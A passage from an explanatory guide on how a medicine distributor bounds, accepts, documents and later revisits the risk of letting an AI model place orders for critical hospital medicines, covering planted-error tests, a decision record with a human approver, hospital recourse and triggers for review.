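The rows differ by a factor of ten and the columns by a factor of five, so the distributor would learn most by finding out whether failures tend to occur together. Waiting for more clean weeks is impractical because, at the correlation in the earlier example, reducing the bound from 50 a week to 5 would take more than ten years of records without a failure. But staff can check immediately whether the model's forecast errors tend to occur in the same weeks. If they do, the distributor should add an alarm on the weekly total and test it by planting whole bad weeks in a copy of the system. An alarm that stops nine out of ten such weeks would reduce the figures in the bottom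 row to about 5 and 26.

The overlap is easier to measure. Planting 50 errors that pass the floor is enough to distinguish a 20% miss rate from a 100% one, but not to show that the top left cell meets the limit. With an upper bound of 260 errors a year and a floor that misses 10% of them, the pharmacist can miss at most 23% of those that reach her. If her true miss rate is 20%, it would take about 800 planted errors to bring the top of its confidence interval below 23%.

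Improving the review would take far less work than measuring it that precisely. If flags and better information helped her correct 47 of 50, the upper limit of the interval for her miss rate would be about 16%. With the floor's rate held at 10%, the top left cell would then be at most 4.2.

### Recording the decision

The evidence so far doesn't justify letting the model order critical medicines on its own. But if the distributor rejects the model, it is left with its present method, whose failures it may not have measured either. For six months, the distributor could let the model raise the present method's orders for critical items but not lower them. This is the restriction suggested earlier, with the present method replacing the transparent forecast. In normal supply, it shouldn't make a serious under-order more likely. Meanwhile, staff would record what the model would have ordered without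 the restriction and compare it with what each hospital used.

The decision record fills the two rows that the distributor left blank when it defined the risk, and adds the terms of the approval.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimate | No serious under-orders in 3,000 past lines before controls, which is too little evidence for a useful rate |
| Upper bound | 5 to 260 a year after controls, depending on whether failures come together and controls miss the same orders; no confidence level |
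| Limit | Six a year, set before the tests |
| Decision | Six months' use, during which the model can raise orders but not lower them |
| Accepted by | The chief pharmacist, who can suspend the model without asking anyone |
| People told | The chief pharmacist of every hospital supplied, and patient groups for medicines with no substitute |
| Vendor supplies | The model version for each order, 30 days' notice of changes, access to the previous version, a test copy, and reports of serious failures at other customers |
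| Expiry | The approval ends after six months unless the chief pharmacist renews it |

The distributor's board can set the limit, but the person who accepts the risk shouldn't be someone who gains from lower stock. Hospitals need to know about the decision so that they can protect patients, for example by holding more of a medicine with no substitute. They also need a way to respond when something goes wrong. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues distinguish recourse (stopping a harm), repair (correcting it), reparation (compensating for it) and prevention. For a hospital, recourse could be a telephone number it can call to stop automatic orders the same day. Repair could be an emergency delivery. Reparation could be a payment towards the cost of treating patients who went without, although payment alone would not get them the medicine in time.

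If a vendor considers failures at other customers confidential, it can report them without naming the customers, and the distributor still learns about faults in the model it shares with them. In Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?*, the data scientist Christian Debes argues that trusting the vendor has never been a good defence. He considers it a warning sign if a vendor can't explain in plain language how its model reaches decisions. Even a clear explanation doesn't replace the tests.

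Staff should also keep the evidence behind the record. A commentary on Mondaq advises companies to save their approval thresholds, test results, vendor checks, human reviews and decisions to override AI. For each override, the distributor should add the reason and what the hospital later used, so that staff can tell whether the change helped.

In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) propose a register for language-model agents that links each risk to particular controls. They expect significant risk to remain even after an organisation adopts several of these controls. An agent that can also negotiate with suppliers or pay them needs separate entries for those powers, because a lower limit on order quantities does not stop it from choosing an unreliable supplier.

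### What reopens the decision

In safety engineering, a safety case is a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough for its setting. Feakins and colleagues stress that it should change throughout the system's life. They warn against "paper safety", where the document only confirms a decision already made. To avoid this, the distributor should state in advance which events would make it reconsider its decision and what would happen to orders in the meantime.

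A new model version reopens the decision whether to accept the remaining risk, because the old test results may no longer apply. Staff should run both versions on the same 5,000 lines and examine every critical order that the new version makes smaller. They should then repeat the planted-error test, since an update can change the mix of errors. Until they finish, the old version or the present method places the orders.

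The distributor needs a threshold at which drift triggers a review. If the model sets stock to cover demand 99% of the time, demand should exceed that level on about 50 of 5,000 lines. The distributor could reopen the decision if demand exceeds the level on more than 100 lines in two consecutive weeks.

The decision to accept the remaining risk should also be reopened if actual failures become too frequent. If serious under-orders occur at a steady rate of six a year, the chance of three or more in a given month is about 1.4%. Three in a month is therefore a reasonable threshold, although it would cause a false alarm in about one year out of six.

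A near miss is a wrong order that would have left a hospital without medicine if the last control had not caught it. Debes says that a responsible team treats a confident wrong answer as a serious incident and checks whether similar inputs also fail, but that most teams record it and move on because the model is right 98% of the time. At 98% accuracy, the distributor would have 100 wrong orders a week. A near miss should reopen the decision to accept the remaining risk for every product that uses the same data or rule, even though no patient was harmed.

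A change of supplier can make a correct model dangerous. Suppose the distributor moves to a manufacturer that takes five weeks to deliver instead of three. An order must then last six weeks, and the hospital that uses 40 vials a week needs a stock target of about 297 vials instead of 207. If nobody updates the lead time in the software, the target will stay at 207 and the chance of running out will rise from 1% to about 91%. A model can also become dangerous when the vendor changes its own suppliers, for instance by moving an ordering agent to a different language model.
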